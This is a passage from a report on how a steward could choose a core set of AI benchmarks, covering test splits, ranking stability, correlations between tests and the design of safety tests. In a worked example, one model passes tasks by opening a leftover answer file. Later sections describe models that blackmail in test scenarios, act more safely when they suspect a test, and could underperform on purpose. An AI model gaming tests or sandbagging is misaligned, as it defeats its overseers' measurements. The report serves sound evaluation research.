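Developers need tasks for trying out those prompts, separate from the tasks that produce the reported score. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests using 70–80% of a test for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, though the right split depends on the test's size. This would suit a core set badly. On a 220-task test, the score of a model that solves half the tasks has a standard error of 3.4 points after one run. Counting only 55 of those tasks would raise the error to 6.7 points. It would be better for the steward to supply separate practice tasks, as MLCommons does for AILuminate.

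Developers should also register an official run before they start it and report every run they complete. Otherwise a developer could run a test ten times and publish only the best five results.

### A worked example with two candidates

Suppose a steward wants a bookkeeping test to support the claim that a model with a higher score makes fewer mistakes when it prepares a small company's monthly accounts without help. There are two candidates, both invented for this example. LedgerWork has 240 tasks, each with bank statements, invoices and a half-finished spreadsheet. LedgerQuiz has 1,000 multiple-choice questions from accountancy exams.

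The steward sets three limits in advance (also invented). At most 5% of tasks may have major faults, the best model must score no higher than 80%, and the standard error after five runs must be no more than 3 points.

**The audit.** An AI auditor flags 60 of LedgerWork's 240 tasks, and accountants confirm major faults in 44 of them. They also check a random 60 of the 180 tasks the auditor passed. Six have major faults, so the accountants read the other 120 and find 12 more. In total, 62 tasks (26%) have major faults. LedgerWork's makers repair 42 and delete 20, leaving 220 tasks that the accountants consider sound.

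LedgerQuiz starts out in much better condition. Its answer key is wrong for only 40 questions, or 4%, so it passes without repairs.

In the trial, the steward runs both tests on five models. It also gives the models real accounts from ten companies, and accountants count the models' mistakes.

| Model | LedgerWork | LedgerQuiz | Average mistakes in real accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 96% | 6 |
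| B | 52% | 97% | 9 |
| C | 44% | 95% | 11 |
| D | 31% | 96% | 15 |
| E | 18% | 91% | 22 |

Model C first scored 49% on LedgerWork. Transcripts showed it had solved 11 tasks by opening an answer file the makers had forgotten to remove, so the steward deleted the file and repeated the runs.

**Noise.** For Model B on LedgerWork, T is 0.16 and R is 0.09. One run gives a standard error of √(0.16/220 + 0.09/220), or 3.4 points. Five runs reduce it to 2.8, just within the limit. Models A and B did the same tasks, so the steward can compare them task by task. The 9-point gap between them has a standard error of 2.7 points and a 95% interval of about 4 to 14 points, so Model A is very probably better at this kind of task.

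LedgerQuiz is far more precise, with a standard error of only about half a point for Model B. But the best score is well over the 80% limit, and the ranking doesn't support the claim. Models A and D score the same, yet D makes two and a half times as many mistakes in real accounts. Model B's 97% is also suspicious, because the key is wrong for 40 questions and someone who knew every correct answer would score only 96%. To reach 97%, Model B must have matched at least ten of the key's wrong answers, which suggests that the key was in its training data.

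The steward admits LedgerWork and refuses LedgerQuiz. In its published reasons, it says that LedgerWork covers monthly accounts for small companies and shouldn't be used to judge tax advice or the accounts of large groups. It also acknowledges that, although the five models ranked in the same order on LedgerWork as on the real accounts, a test of some other office skill might have ranked them the same way. It therefore promises to repeat the comparison with more models. Five runs at $4 per task will cost a developer $4,400 for each model.

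The makers of LedgerQuiz could apply again with new, harder questions and a narrower claim, for example that the test measures knowledge of accounting rules.

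## Should the set be small, or should developers draw on a broad open collection?

A bookkeeping test that costs $4,400 per model is a small burden by itself, but a steward could easily find fifty more tests worth running. The steward has to decide whether to name a few tests that every developer runs or keep a large open collection from which developers choose. A short list makes models easier to compare, while a collection covers more of what they can do. The choice depends largely on how much readers would learn from each extra test.

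### Three large collections

BIG-bench began with an open call to researchers. About 450 authors submitted 204 tasks to a public code repository, where others reviewed them. Its most influential product was probably BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of tasks that earlier models had done poorly on. Hugging Face used this selection as one of the six tests in the second version of its leaderboard.

Stanford University's HELM is also broad, and it measures accuracy, robustness, efficiency and other qualities. But its maintainers run the tests themselves, so developers don't choose among them and the results are nearly complete. In one version of HELM's data for the knowledge test MMLU, 22 of 23 models had scores on all 57 subjects, as Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues report in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026).

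Inspect Evals, from the UK AI Security Institute, comes closest to an open collection. Outside contributors add versions of published benchmarks that run on the institute's Inspect software, and maintainers review the code. Anyone can then run the same version of a test, which removes one cause of conflicting scores. The maintainers also have to keep each added benchmark working.

When developers and leaderboards each decide what to test, the results have many more gaps than HELM's. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) gathered public scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks and found scores for only 7.6% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Even after they merged near-duplicates and dropped the models and benchmarks with the fewest results, the figure was only 23.3%.

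### What readers gain from a short list

A short compulsory list stops developers from reporting only the tests on which their models do well. Suppose two models are equally good, and each has an even chance of coming out ahead on any test. With 40 tests to choose from, each developer can expect to lead on about 20, so both could publish ten genuine results in which their own model wins every time. If both had to report the same eight tests, they couldn't leave out the ones they lost.

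*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) calls this kind of selection "rigging the lottery". It reports that research on recommender systems and reinforcement learning had no established common set of tests, so researchers could choose tests that suited their models, perhaps without meaning to.

Statistics can make up for some of the missing scores, which helps the case for an open collection. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes a way to put results from different benchmarks on one scale. It estimates how hard each benchmark is by using the scores of models tested on several benchmarks. Epoch AI now combines 41 benchmarks this way. But the method needs overlapping results, and 22 of the 29 tests at the three big launches of late 2026 appeared at only one launch. It also can't recover the bad scores that developers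 leave out. A short common list would make the method work better by guaranteeing some overlap.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take several days, and that developers run the same ones repeatedly while building a model. Tests of agents are especially expensive because the model works through many steps. At the $13.04 per task that Artificial Analysis paid to test Claude Fable 5.1, five runs of a 100-task test would cost about $6,500. Eight such tests would cost about $52,000, and forty about $261,000. A large company could pay either amount, but a university or small developer would struggle to pay the larger one.

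A steward with a few dozen experts could thoroughly audit the quality of eight tests, but if the set had several hundred tests, it would mostly have to trust the people who made them.

### What a broad collection adds

Eight tests can't cover medicine, law, chemistry, translation and everything else people do with AI models. A list of hard technical problems can also miss what ordinary users care about. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) compares models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, with their results on LMArena, where people judge the answers. The models that did better on the puzzles weren't necessarily the ones people preferred. A steward can reduce both problems by choosing tests of different kinds, but no short list can eliminate them.

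Breadth also makes it harder to raise an overall score by training on a few tests. A 30-point gain on one test raises the average of six tests by 5 points, but the average of 60 by only half a point. But the protection is weaker than it looks. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many of MMLU's 57 subjects a developer would have to train on to put its model first among the 22 in the HELM data. For the median model, it was 16 subjects, or 28%.

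That figure is for a ranking by average score. When Gordienko and colleagues ranked models by "mean win rate", the share of models that a model matches or beats on a subject, averaged over all subjects, the developer needed to train on 44.5 subjects (78%). A huge gain on one subject helps less under this rule, because a model can't do better than first place. On BIG-Bench Hard, the figures were 54% of tasks for the average score and 92% for the win rate. The study assumed that training on a task always produces a perfect score and never harms performance elsewhere, so real developers would probably need to train on more tasks.

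These calculations apply only when everyone takes every test. A developer that picks its own tests from a collection doesn't need to train towards any of them, since it can leave out the ones its model does badly on. A short list with secret questions may therefore be harder to game than a large collection from which developers choose freely.

An official list could also narrow research. Dehghani and colleagues describe how reviewers came to expect GLUE results from anyone proposing a new language model. Most GLUE tasks involve comparing two pieces of text, which suited models that could process both together. Other plausible tasks might have encouraged different designs. A steward can reduce this danger by replacing tests regularly and explaining what they leave out, but researchers will still focus mostly on the listed tests.

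A field still ends up with standard benchmarks when no single body chooses them. Dehghani and colleagues argue that the research community chooses them informally, and that a test can become standard for reasons that have little to do with its quality. Nobody has to justify or correct such a choice. Some people may object to letting one body define progress at all. That body would have more concentrated power, but people would know whom to challenge about its choices.

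### The benchmark lottery

*The Benchmark Lottery* argues more broadly that a model can seem best because of which tests a field happens to use. Dehghani and colleagues ranked about 55 models by their scores on different subsets of SuperGLUE's eight tasks. The 70 possible subsets of four tasks produced six different winners and nearly 60 different orderings of the top three.

The same problem appears in VTAB, a suite of 19 image tasks. Its tasks fall into three groups: ordinary photographs, specialised images such as medical scans, and questions about the structure of a scene. Of the 32 models tested, a different one did best in each group.

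Many of the SuperGLUE models were variations on similar designs, so their scores may have been close, and chance could explain some of the changes at the top. Even so, small differences like these often determine who can claim first place.

This argument doesn't clearly favour either a short list or an open collection. The choice of tests on a short list is still partly arbitrary, but it is the same for everyone, whereas an open collection lets each developer choose the tests that suit it. Before approving a list, a steward could measure how much the choice of tests matters by removing each test in turn and publishing how often the leading model changes.

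### One extra test can change the winner

Adding a test can have the same effect as swapping one. Suppose Model A is better at mathematics and Model B at coding:

| | Maths | Coding | Average of two | Second maths test | Average of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 70 | 82 | **74** |
| Model B | 70 | 75 | **72.5** | 71 | 72 |

Model B has the higher average on the original two tests. The second maths test adds almost no information, because each model scores nearly the same on it as on the first. But adding it raises mathematics from half of the average to two-thirds, which puts Model A ahead.

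The steward could avoid this by averaging within each field first. Model A would then have 81 for maths and 60 for coding, an average of 70.5. Model B would have 70.5 and 75, an average of 72.75, and would lead again.

This works only if the steward knows which tests belong together. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) found that BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, two of the six tests on Hugging Face's second leaderboard, ranked models almost identically (a correlation of 0.96). One appears to test reasoning and the other knowledge, so averaging by field would have treated them as different. When Sha and Zhao gave the six tests random weights, the top model changed 38% of the time. The model that led with equal weights ranked 441st of 4,576 in mathematics.

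### Diversity and stability

Zhang and Hardt (2024) studied this problem more generally in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*. They compared suites to elections in which each task votes by ranking the models, then asked how much the tasks disagreed and how easily the overall result could change.

Their measure of disagreement, which they call diversity, starts by adding up each model's ranks over all the tasks. For n tasks and m models, it is

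W = 1 − 12Σ/(n²(m³ − m))

Σ is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. If two tasks rank three models in the same order, the totals are 2, 4 and 6. The average is 4, Σ is 8, and diversity is 0. If the tasks rank them in opposite orders, every total is 4, Σ is 0, and diversity is 1.

To measure stability in suites that average scores, Zhang and Hardt replaced some of the correct answers in a task with random ones. This brings the models' scores on that task closer together without changing their order. On a yes-or-no test, for example, randomising half the answers would change scores of 80% and 60% to 65% and 55%. An algorithm searched for the amounts of randomness that would change the overall ranking most. The more the ranking changed, the more "sensitive" the suite was.

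| Suite | Tasks | Models | Diversity | Pairs of models that swapped order | Largest move by one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 8 | 28 | 0.13 | 12% | About 9 places |
| GLUE | 9 | 87 | 0.16 | 11% | About 62 places |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, first version | 6 | 100 | 0.82 | 54% | About 85 places |

Among the seven suites of this kind, the more diverse ones were more sensitive. The correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 when Zhang and Hardt measured sensitivity by counting swapped pairs and 0.77 when they used the largest move. No real suite did much better than a simple mixture of two artificial ones, one with identical tasks and one with random scores.

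These are worst cases, in which the algorithm could randomise up to 99% of a task's answers, practically removing the task from the average. Sensitivity therefore measures how much a ranking depends on the weight of each task, and an ordinary update would usually change the ranking much less. The connection with diversity is also partly a matter of logic, because if all tasks rank the models identically, no change in weights can alter the result. But even when at least half of every task's answers stayed correct, 13% of pairs of models on the first Open LLM Leaderboard could swap, and one model could move about 45 places.

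Adding a model to a ranking by win rate can also change the order of the others. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks in which two models tie for first place. A new model then beats one of them on three tasks and the other on none, which breaks the tie even though the original models' results haven't changed. Among eleven suites that rank by win rate, the more diverse ones again tended to be more sensitive, but the correlations were weaker, at 0.61 and 0.50. The researchers had to estimate some missing scores in these suites.

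HELM's maintainers originally chose win rates because their tests used different scales. But a model's win rate depends on which other models it is compared with, and partly for this reason they used average scores for HELM Capabilities in 2025. This meant giving up the rule that Gordienko and colleagues found hardest to manipulate.

Zhang and Hardt connect the problem to Arrow's impossibility theorem from voting theory, which shows that no rule for combining rankings can satisfy a few reasonable conditions for every possible pattern of votes. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, reply that real benchmark results don't include every possible pattern. For example, it may be possible to arrange the models in a line so that, on every measure, results get steadily worse on either side of that measure's best model. If so, ranking each pair of models by which one does better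 on most measures gives a consistent overall ranking, and adding new models doesn't change the order of the old ones.

They looked for this pattern in HELM's MMLU results, using 3,486 combinations of models and measures. It held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of those combinations (41%), so stable rankings are sometimes possible, but a steward can't assume them. When they ranked models by average position on accuracy, speed and length of answer, adding one model reversed the order of others in 44 of the 57 subjects. In one subject, adding Llama 2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth, although Llama 2 was the least accurate model there.

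The individual scores are still just as useful, so a steward could publish each one separately without producing an overall ranking. Other people would calculate one, but readers could at least see the scores it was based on. The Max Planck Institute offers free software, *BenchBench* (2024), that calculates diversity and sensitivity, which a steward could use to check a proposed list before publishing it.

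### How much do different tests repeat each other?

If most tests rank models in much the same order, a steward loses little by choosing a few. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means two tests rank models identically and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different categories. A coding test therefore predicts a model's rank in mathematics nearly as well as another maths test does.

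Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried to predict missing scores from known ones, using 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Their method, BenchPress, describes each model mainly by two numbers. The first reflects general capability, and the second separates models that are relatively good at coding and long documents from those relatively good at web research and competition maths.

When half of a model's scores were hidden, predictions of those scores had a median error of 4.6 points. The five tests that best predicted all the others were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces ratings, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, with a median error of 3.93 points. Five cheaper tests did almost as well, at 4.55.

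That is impressive for five tests, but it doesn't mean a core set needs only five:

- A typical error of about four points is larger than many of the gaps between leading models. BenchPress put two models in the right order 92.1% of the time when their scores were at least five points apart, but only 83.8% of the time when close results also counted.
- The researchers chose the five tests using the same data on which they measured the error, and they counted the five known scores as errors of zero. Both choices make the result look better.
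- They report that two factors explain more than 90% of the variation, but could check this only on small groups of models with complete scores. The group with the most tests had 13 tests and just six models.

The five tests are also poor choices for a list today, and Artificial Analysis has already dropped or replaced three of them. The old tests predict well partly because the data include models ranging from tiny ones to the best of early 2026, and an easy test can separate those. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that the selection is not a permanent list, and that a predictable test can still be worth running because it may show where a model fails or whether it was trained on the questions.

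Epoch AI points out that including models with a wide range of release dates raises the correlations between benchmarks, since models several years apart differ on almost any task. In an extreme case of how the choice of models affects the results, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of about 0.5 between scores on a maths test and a reasoning test called MuSR among 4,576 models, but −0.64 within a selected group of 188. In that smaller group, models that were better at one test tended to be worse at the other. Sha and Zhao attribute the difference to model size, because larger models tend to do better on both tests. A steward interested in the best current models should therefore calculate correlations for those models alone, even though the smaller sample makes the results less certain.

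Some abilities also seem to be fairly separate. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found a positive correlation between every pair of tests it compared, but the correlation between the coding test HumanEval and MMLU-Pro was only 0.04. Some of its comparisons used as few as five models, so that figure could easily change. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one dimension accounts for most of the variation in scores on 39 benchmarks. Part of the remaining variation is a pattern typical of Anthropic's Claude models. Someone choosing between two companies' models may care about this sort of difference.

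**Counting what a suite really measures.** Sha and Zhao propose a simple measure called effective dimensionality:

ED = 1/(λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the share of the variation between models that lies along one independent direction. If six tests measured six unrelated abilities equally well, each share would be 1/6 and the result would be 6. For Hugging Face's six tests, the largest share was about 76%, and the result was 1.7.

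The names of a benchmark's categories are a poor guide to how many distinct things it measures. That number was 1.1 for MMLU-Pro, which has 14 subjects from biology to economics. It was 1.5 for a leaderboard with 20 categories of tool use when Sha and Zhao analysed its individual tasks, and at least eight for BigCodeBench, which has only one label (practical coding). A steward that picked one test from each of ten subjects could therefore end up measuring almost the same thing ten times.

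The same can happen within one field. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) analysed 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that a single component explained 95% of the variation between models. It covered only ten models, so it is weak evidence about cybersecurity as a whole, but it suggests a few good tests might be enough to rank models there.

### A permanent measurement team in place of a list

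Some researchers would put the effort into a permanent organisation instead of any particular set of tests. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that leading benchmarks often become saturated within two years. They advise decision-makers to stop looking for a definitive benchmark. They want governments and charities to pay instead for work outside the leading AI companies that keeps producing new tests, protects secret ones and follows how models perform on real tasks. The report mentions tests with new questions every month and tests that generate their questions as they run.

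*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) also treats evaluation as a continuous activity. It notes that the EU's AI Act requires some developers to evaluate models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" but doesn't say which benchmarks to use. It argues that regulators avoid detailed rules because the technology changes so fast that such rules would soon be obsolete. Much of the paper's advice is for companies testing their own AI agents. These companies need tests suited to each product more than a common list.

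This is a good argument against a fixed list, but a core set is supposed to change. A permanent team would still have to publish a list so that outsiders could see which results were missing. The RAND proposal therefore works better as a description of the steward's job than as an alternative to a core set.

### A core, modules and an open pool

A steward could combine the two approaches by asking every developer to run a small core, adding modules for particular fields, and keeping an open pool of other tests:

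| Part | Possible size | Who chooses the tests | What developers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 6–10 tests | The steward | Run every test or explain the gap |
| Field module | 1–3 tests per field | The steward, with experts in the field | Run the whole module if they advertise the model for that field |
| Open pool | No limit | Anyone may add one | Run whichever they like |

The sizes are a judgement, not a research result. Scores on five tests predict scores on others fairly well, but a steward also needs tests for abilities that don't follow the general pattern and a replacement for when one test fails. In a trial on 27 newly released models, BenchPress's median error fell from 4.83 points with five known scores to 2.57 with ten. Part of this improvement is automatic, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos again counted known scores as perfect predictions.

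Modules would cover uses that the small core set leaves out. A company that sells a model to hospitals would run the medical module, while a company that sells only a coding assistant wouldn't. If modules were optional, though, developers could choose the flattering ones, much as companies pick favourable parts of MLPerf. Requiring companies to run the modules that match their own advertising would make this harder. The steward could also withhold a module score from anyone who skipped one of the module's tests, as SPEC does with its suites. There would still be disputes about whether a phrase like "useful for science" counts as advertising for chemistry.

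New tests could be tried out in the open pool. Once enough models had taken a test, the steward could try to predict their scores on it from their scores on the core tests. If the prediction errors were about as large as the test's own standard error, the test would add little to a comparison of models. If the predictions were off by 12 points on a test with a standard error of 3, the test might measure something new, or it might be badly made, so the steward would have to audit it before admitting it to the core.

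This selection method shouldn't apply to warning tests, because their scores are perfectly predictable until the first model passes. The steward should choose these tests for the harm they could reveal.

The pool could also help catch developers who train towards the core. After a model's release, the steward could draw ten tests at random from the pool and run them itself. A model that did unusually well on the core but no better than its rivals on the random tests would deserve a closer look. The check isn't conclusive, because the model might be better at what the core measures. Many pool tests would also be public, so a developer could have trained on them too.

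The mixed design takes more work to run than a single list, and the core would still get most of the attention. A new steward could reasonably start with the core alone and add modules once it had enough experts. The extra cost to developers would be modest. At the $6,500 per test calculated above, a core of eight tests plus one module of two would cost $65,000, a quarter of the cost of running forty tests.

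## How can the set cover safety?

Some of the six to ten core tests would have to cover safety. Choosing them is harder than choosing a coding test, because people use the name "safety test" for three different things:

- Dangerous-ability tests measure whether a model could do serious harm or help someone else do it, for example by building a cyberattack. A high score is a warning.
- Tests of harmful tendencies measure what a model does unprompted or under pressure. One such test puts models in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone or leak information.
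- Safeguard tests measure whether a system refuses to help with misuse while still answering harmless requests. AILuminate covers only the first half of this.

Developers should test dangerous abilities with the safeguards switched off, because an attacker might get around them or steal the model. They should test the safeguards themselves on the product that customers use.

### Why the scores can't be averaged

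Suppose a steward turned each kind of result into a percentage, with higher numbers meaning safer. These figures are invented:

| | Dangerous tasks failed | Pressured situations handled safely | Harmful requests refused | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 60% | 40% | 65% |
| Model B | 10% | 90% | 95% | 65% |

The two models have the same average but pose very different risks. Model A refuses few harmful requests, but it couldn't help much with them. Model B could do great harm and is safe only as long as its safeguards hold, so its developer needs much stronger protection against jailbreaks and theft.

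Adding capability scores would make the average even harder to interpret. If Model B became better at programming, its coding score would rise and its percentage of failed hacking tasks would fall, and the two changes might cancel out.

Real results don't fit on one scale either. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models' results on eight safety benchmarks. A single underlying factor explained only 47% of the variation, while three factors explained 77%.

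Even within a safeguard test, models that do better on one half can do worse on the other. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

Some benchmarks mix safety and capability in one score. AgentHarm gives a model harmful tasks with several steps and counts a failed attempt as safe, just like a refusal. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on it. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with the second-lowest score on GPQA's science questions, came out safest, but it did badly on a test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. Its AgentHarm score doesn't separate refusals from failed attempts, so a steward using such a test should require a figure for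 each.

### Safetywashing

A safety score can also rise just because a model has become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used that word for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They measured how easily this could happen in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and the school mathematics test GSM8K.
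2. They put the benchmarks on a common scale and found the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. It explained about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A higher safety score always meant safer.

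For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other. Ren and colleagues treated anything under 0.4 as low.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids popular misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
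| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves well in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge that could help make weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks closely track capability. One of them was TruthfulQA, which Hugging Face used on its first Open LLM Leaderboard.

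The scoring formula alone can create the connection. A well-calibrated model is one whose confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. A common measure, the Brier score, is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

c is the model's stated confidence in an answer, and p is how often it is right at that level of confidence. A lower Brier score is better. Suppose one model is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time, and another is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first part is zero for each, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24 because the second part is lower for the more accurate model. Among the chat models, performance on the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure based on the first part alone.

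A safety test whose scores correlate highly with capability adds little to a list that already measures capability. The test can still be useful, because models may really become more truthful as they learn more, and users benefit whatever the cause. A low correlation doesn't show that a test is good, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

The result of this check also means different things for the three kinds of test. A steward should expect dangerous abilities to grow with general capability, so WMDP's strong negative correlation is not a reason to reject it. For tests of tendencies and safeguards, a strong positive correlation is a reason to look for a better test.

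**Later studies.** Newer work supports the main finding but complicates the details. Desai and colleagues studied BBQ, a test of social bias. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings for accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with their rankings on reasoning tests than with their rankings on other bias tests. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

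Tests meant to cover the same aspect of safety also ranked models quite differently. The grading method was a better predictor of whether two tests would agree than the concept they were meant to measure, especially when an AI model did the grading. A concept such as bias may have several separate parts, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the tests are badly made. Still, a steward that replaced one refusal test with another couldn't assume that the ranking would stay the same.

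Correlations from a few models can also mislead. Among seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm and R-Judge, a test of whether a model recognises harmless behaviour, suggesting a trade-off. Among 18 models the correlation was +0.02. More capable models also seemed more likely to blackmail or leak in the fictional situations, but the correlation between capability and good behaviour weakened from −0.44 with 21 models to −0.16 with 40, and even this change could be due to chance. A steward should therefore recalculate these correlations as new models come out, and avoid admitting or rejecting a test based on a handful of models.

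### The same name for different measurements

*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026. Of these, 165 are only in English. The catalogue lists the code repositories of 137 as stale, which suggests that a steward would often have to take over a benchmark's maintenance as well as choose it.

The bigger problem is that benchmarks use the same names for incompatible measurements:

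| Name of the score | What it can mean |
|---|---|
| Safety score | Never revealing forbidden information; meeting an individual user's safety needs; a weighted score for medical safety |
| Refusal or compliance rate | Refusing harmful requests; refusing harmless ones; declining to answer when unsure; following professional ethics |
| Attack success rate | The share of attacks that work; the number of different strategies that work; how severe the resulting harm is |
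| Accuracy | Classifying prompts correctly; answering factual questions; obeying explicit rules |

For example, if ten successful jailbreak prompts use the same trick, one benchmark could count them as ten successes and another as only one, so the two benchmarks' results don't belong in the same column.

Solanke's catalogue shows that such clashes occur but doesn't count how often. As a fairly simple remedy, the steward should publish, for every safety score, what counts as one case, who or what judges it, and how the judgements become a number.

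The choice of formula matters too. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and says whether each one is unsafe. The headline result is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would have a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that this score was higher than those of five of the 21 real models they tested. The program's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its success rates on safe and unsafe records, would be only 0.5.

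The NESSiE benchmark prevents a similar trick by pairing tasks. In one task the model must withhold information, and in the other it must provide information that the user is allowed to have. The joint score counts a pair only if the model handles both tasks correctly. A model that always refuses would score 100% for safety and 0% for helpfulness, so its joint score would be zero. A model that scores 90% on each half could have a joint score as low as 80%, because its failures might fall on different pairs. A core set could score safeguards in the same way.

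### What benchmark developers told researchers

Better-made benchmarks would still do little good if companies ignored them. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks, four in industry and one in academia. Those in industry said their companies don't rely on published benchmarks for safety decisions. The companies use internal testing instead, including red-teaming (in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave), user logs and feedback.

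Some of the developers saw disagreement among the people labelling a benchmark about whether something is harmful as a fault to fix. One, who worked on mental health, had organised group discussions and several rounds of labelling because even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree. Another thought such disagreement reflected real differences in people's ideas of safety, for example because stereotypes vary between countries, and wanted benchmarks to include the full range of views.

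The right way to handle disagreement between raters may depend on the test. Two experts who disagree about whether an attack program works can run it. If they disagree about whether a joke is hateful, more training may only teach them to follow the same convention. A majority vote, like the one MLCommons uses to label training examples for its evaluator, treats a two-to-one decision the same as a unanimous one. A steward could instead publish how often raters disagreed and report separate scores for clear and disputed cases.

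Only one of the five regularly updated a benchmark. The others had no plans to, mainly because of the cost and lack of incentives, and one had lost motivation after never hearing whether anyone used the test. A core set would at least solve the last problem, since its steward would know who was using each test.

Five people are too few to show what the whole industry does. Li and colleagues found them mainly through their own contacts and social media. The benchmarks covered subjects such as bias, toxicity and mental health, so the interviews reveal little about tests for weapons or cyberattacks. But they raise the possibility that companies would run the core tests and publish the scores while basing their decisions on other evidence. To find out, a steward could ask each developer which results influenced its decision to release a model.

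### When a model recognises the test

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a test of harmful tendencies won't show how it usually behaves. A model that recognised a test of dangerous abilities could in principle do badly on purpose and seem less dangerous than it is.

*SayDo* (2026) offers recent evidence of this from robotics. It tested whether models give robots unsafe commands. Where researchers could read the model's reasoning, the model appeared to suspect a test in 19% of single-turn episodes, compared with 6% of episodes in which it controlled the robot continuously and saw the results of its actions. Most of the episodes with apparent suspicion came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it appeared to suspect a test and in 39% of the others.

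The effect on the overall result depends on how often a model is suspicious. If DeepSeek's model suspected a test 20% of the time, its measured rate of unsafe behaviour would be 36% (0.2 × 24 + 0.8 × 39), slightly below the 39% rate when it isn't suspicious. If it was suspicious 90% of the time, the measured rate would fall to 25.5%, and the test would greatly underestimate the danger. These estimates assume that suspicion causes the better behaviour, which the study doesn't prove. Tasks that are obviously dangerous might make a model both more suspicious and more careful. In one episode, the model suspected it was in a test where it should refuse, but went ahead anyway.

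*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises mixed results from several experiments that directly changed models' awareness of being tested. In one, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model took covert actions. In another, similar changes had little or no effect on the answers of open-weight models. A third found that information about evaluations learned in training may make a model behave more safely even if it never mentions a test. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore only a partial check, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

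*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one leading model because the model so often produced text saying that it was being tested.

A steward can check candidates for this weakness before admitting them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes software that measures how easily models can recognise a given benchmark as a test, and that works with any test written for Inspect. A single "awareness score" for each model wouldn't be enough, though. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring awareness in open models and found that the results were barely correlated. It recommends rewriting test tasks to look more like ordinary use and varying their format, which would also let the steward see whether models behave differently when a task looks less like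 a test.

### Tests that must stay partly secret

Developers usually keep test questions secret to prevent contamination. Tests on biological and chemical weapons also need secrecy because publishing them could reveal information that safeguards are meant to protect. A good question may describe a useful step towards a weapon, and the answer key may explain how to carry it out.

Outsiders still need enough information to judge the result. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for this purpose after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

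| Group | Examples of what a developer should report |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | Who might misuse the model and how, and which scores would show that it has or lacks the ability |
| Construction and grading | Number and type of questions, how experts checked the answers, and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | Exact model version, which safeguards were on, and how testers tried to get the best performance |
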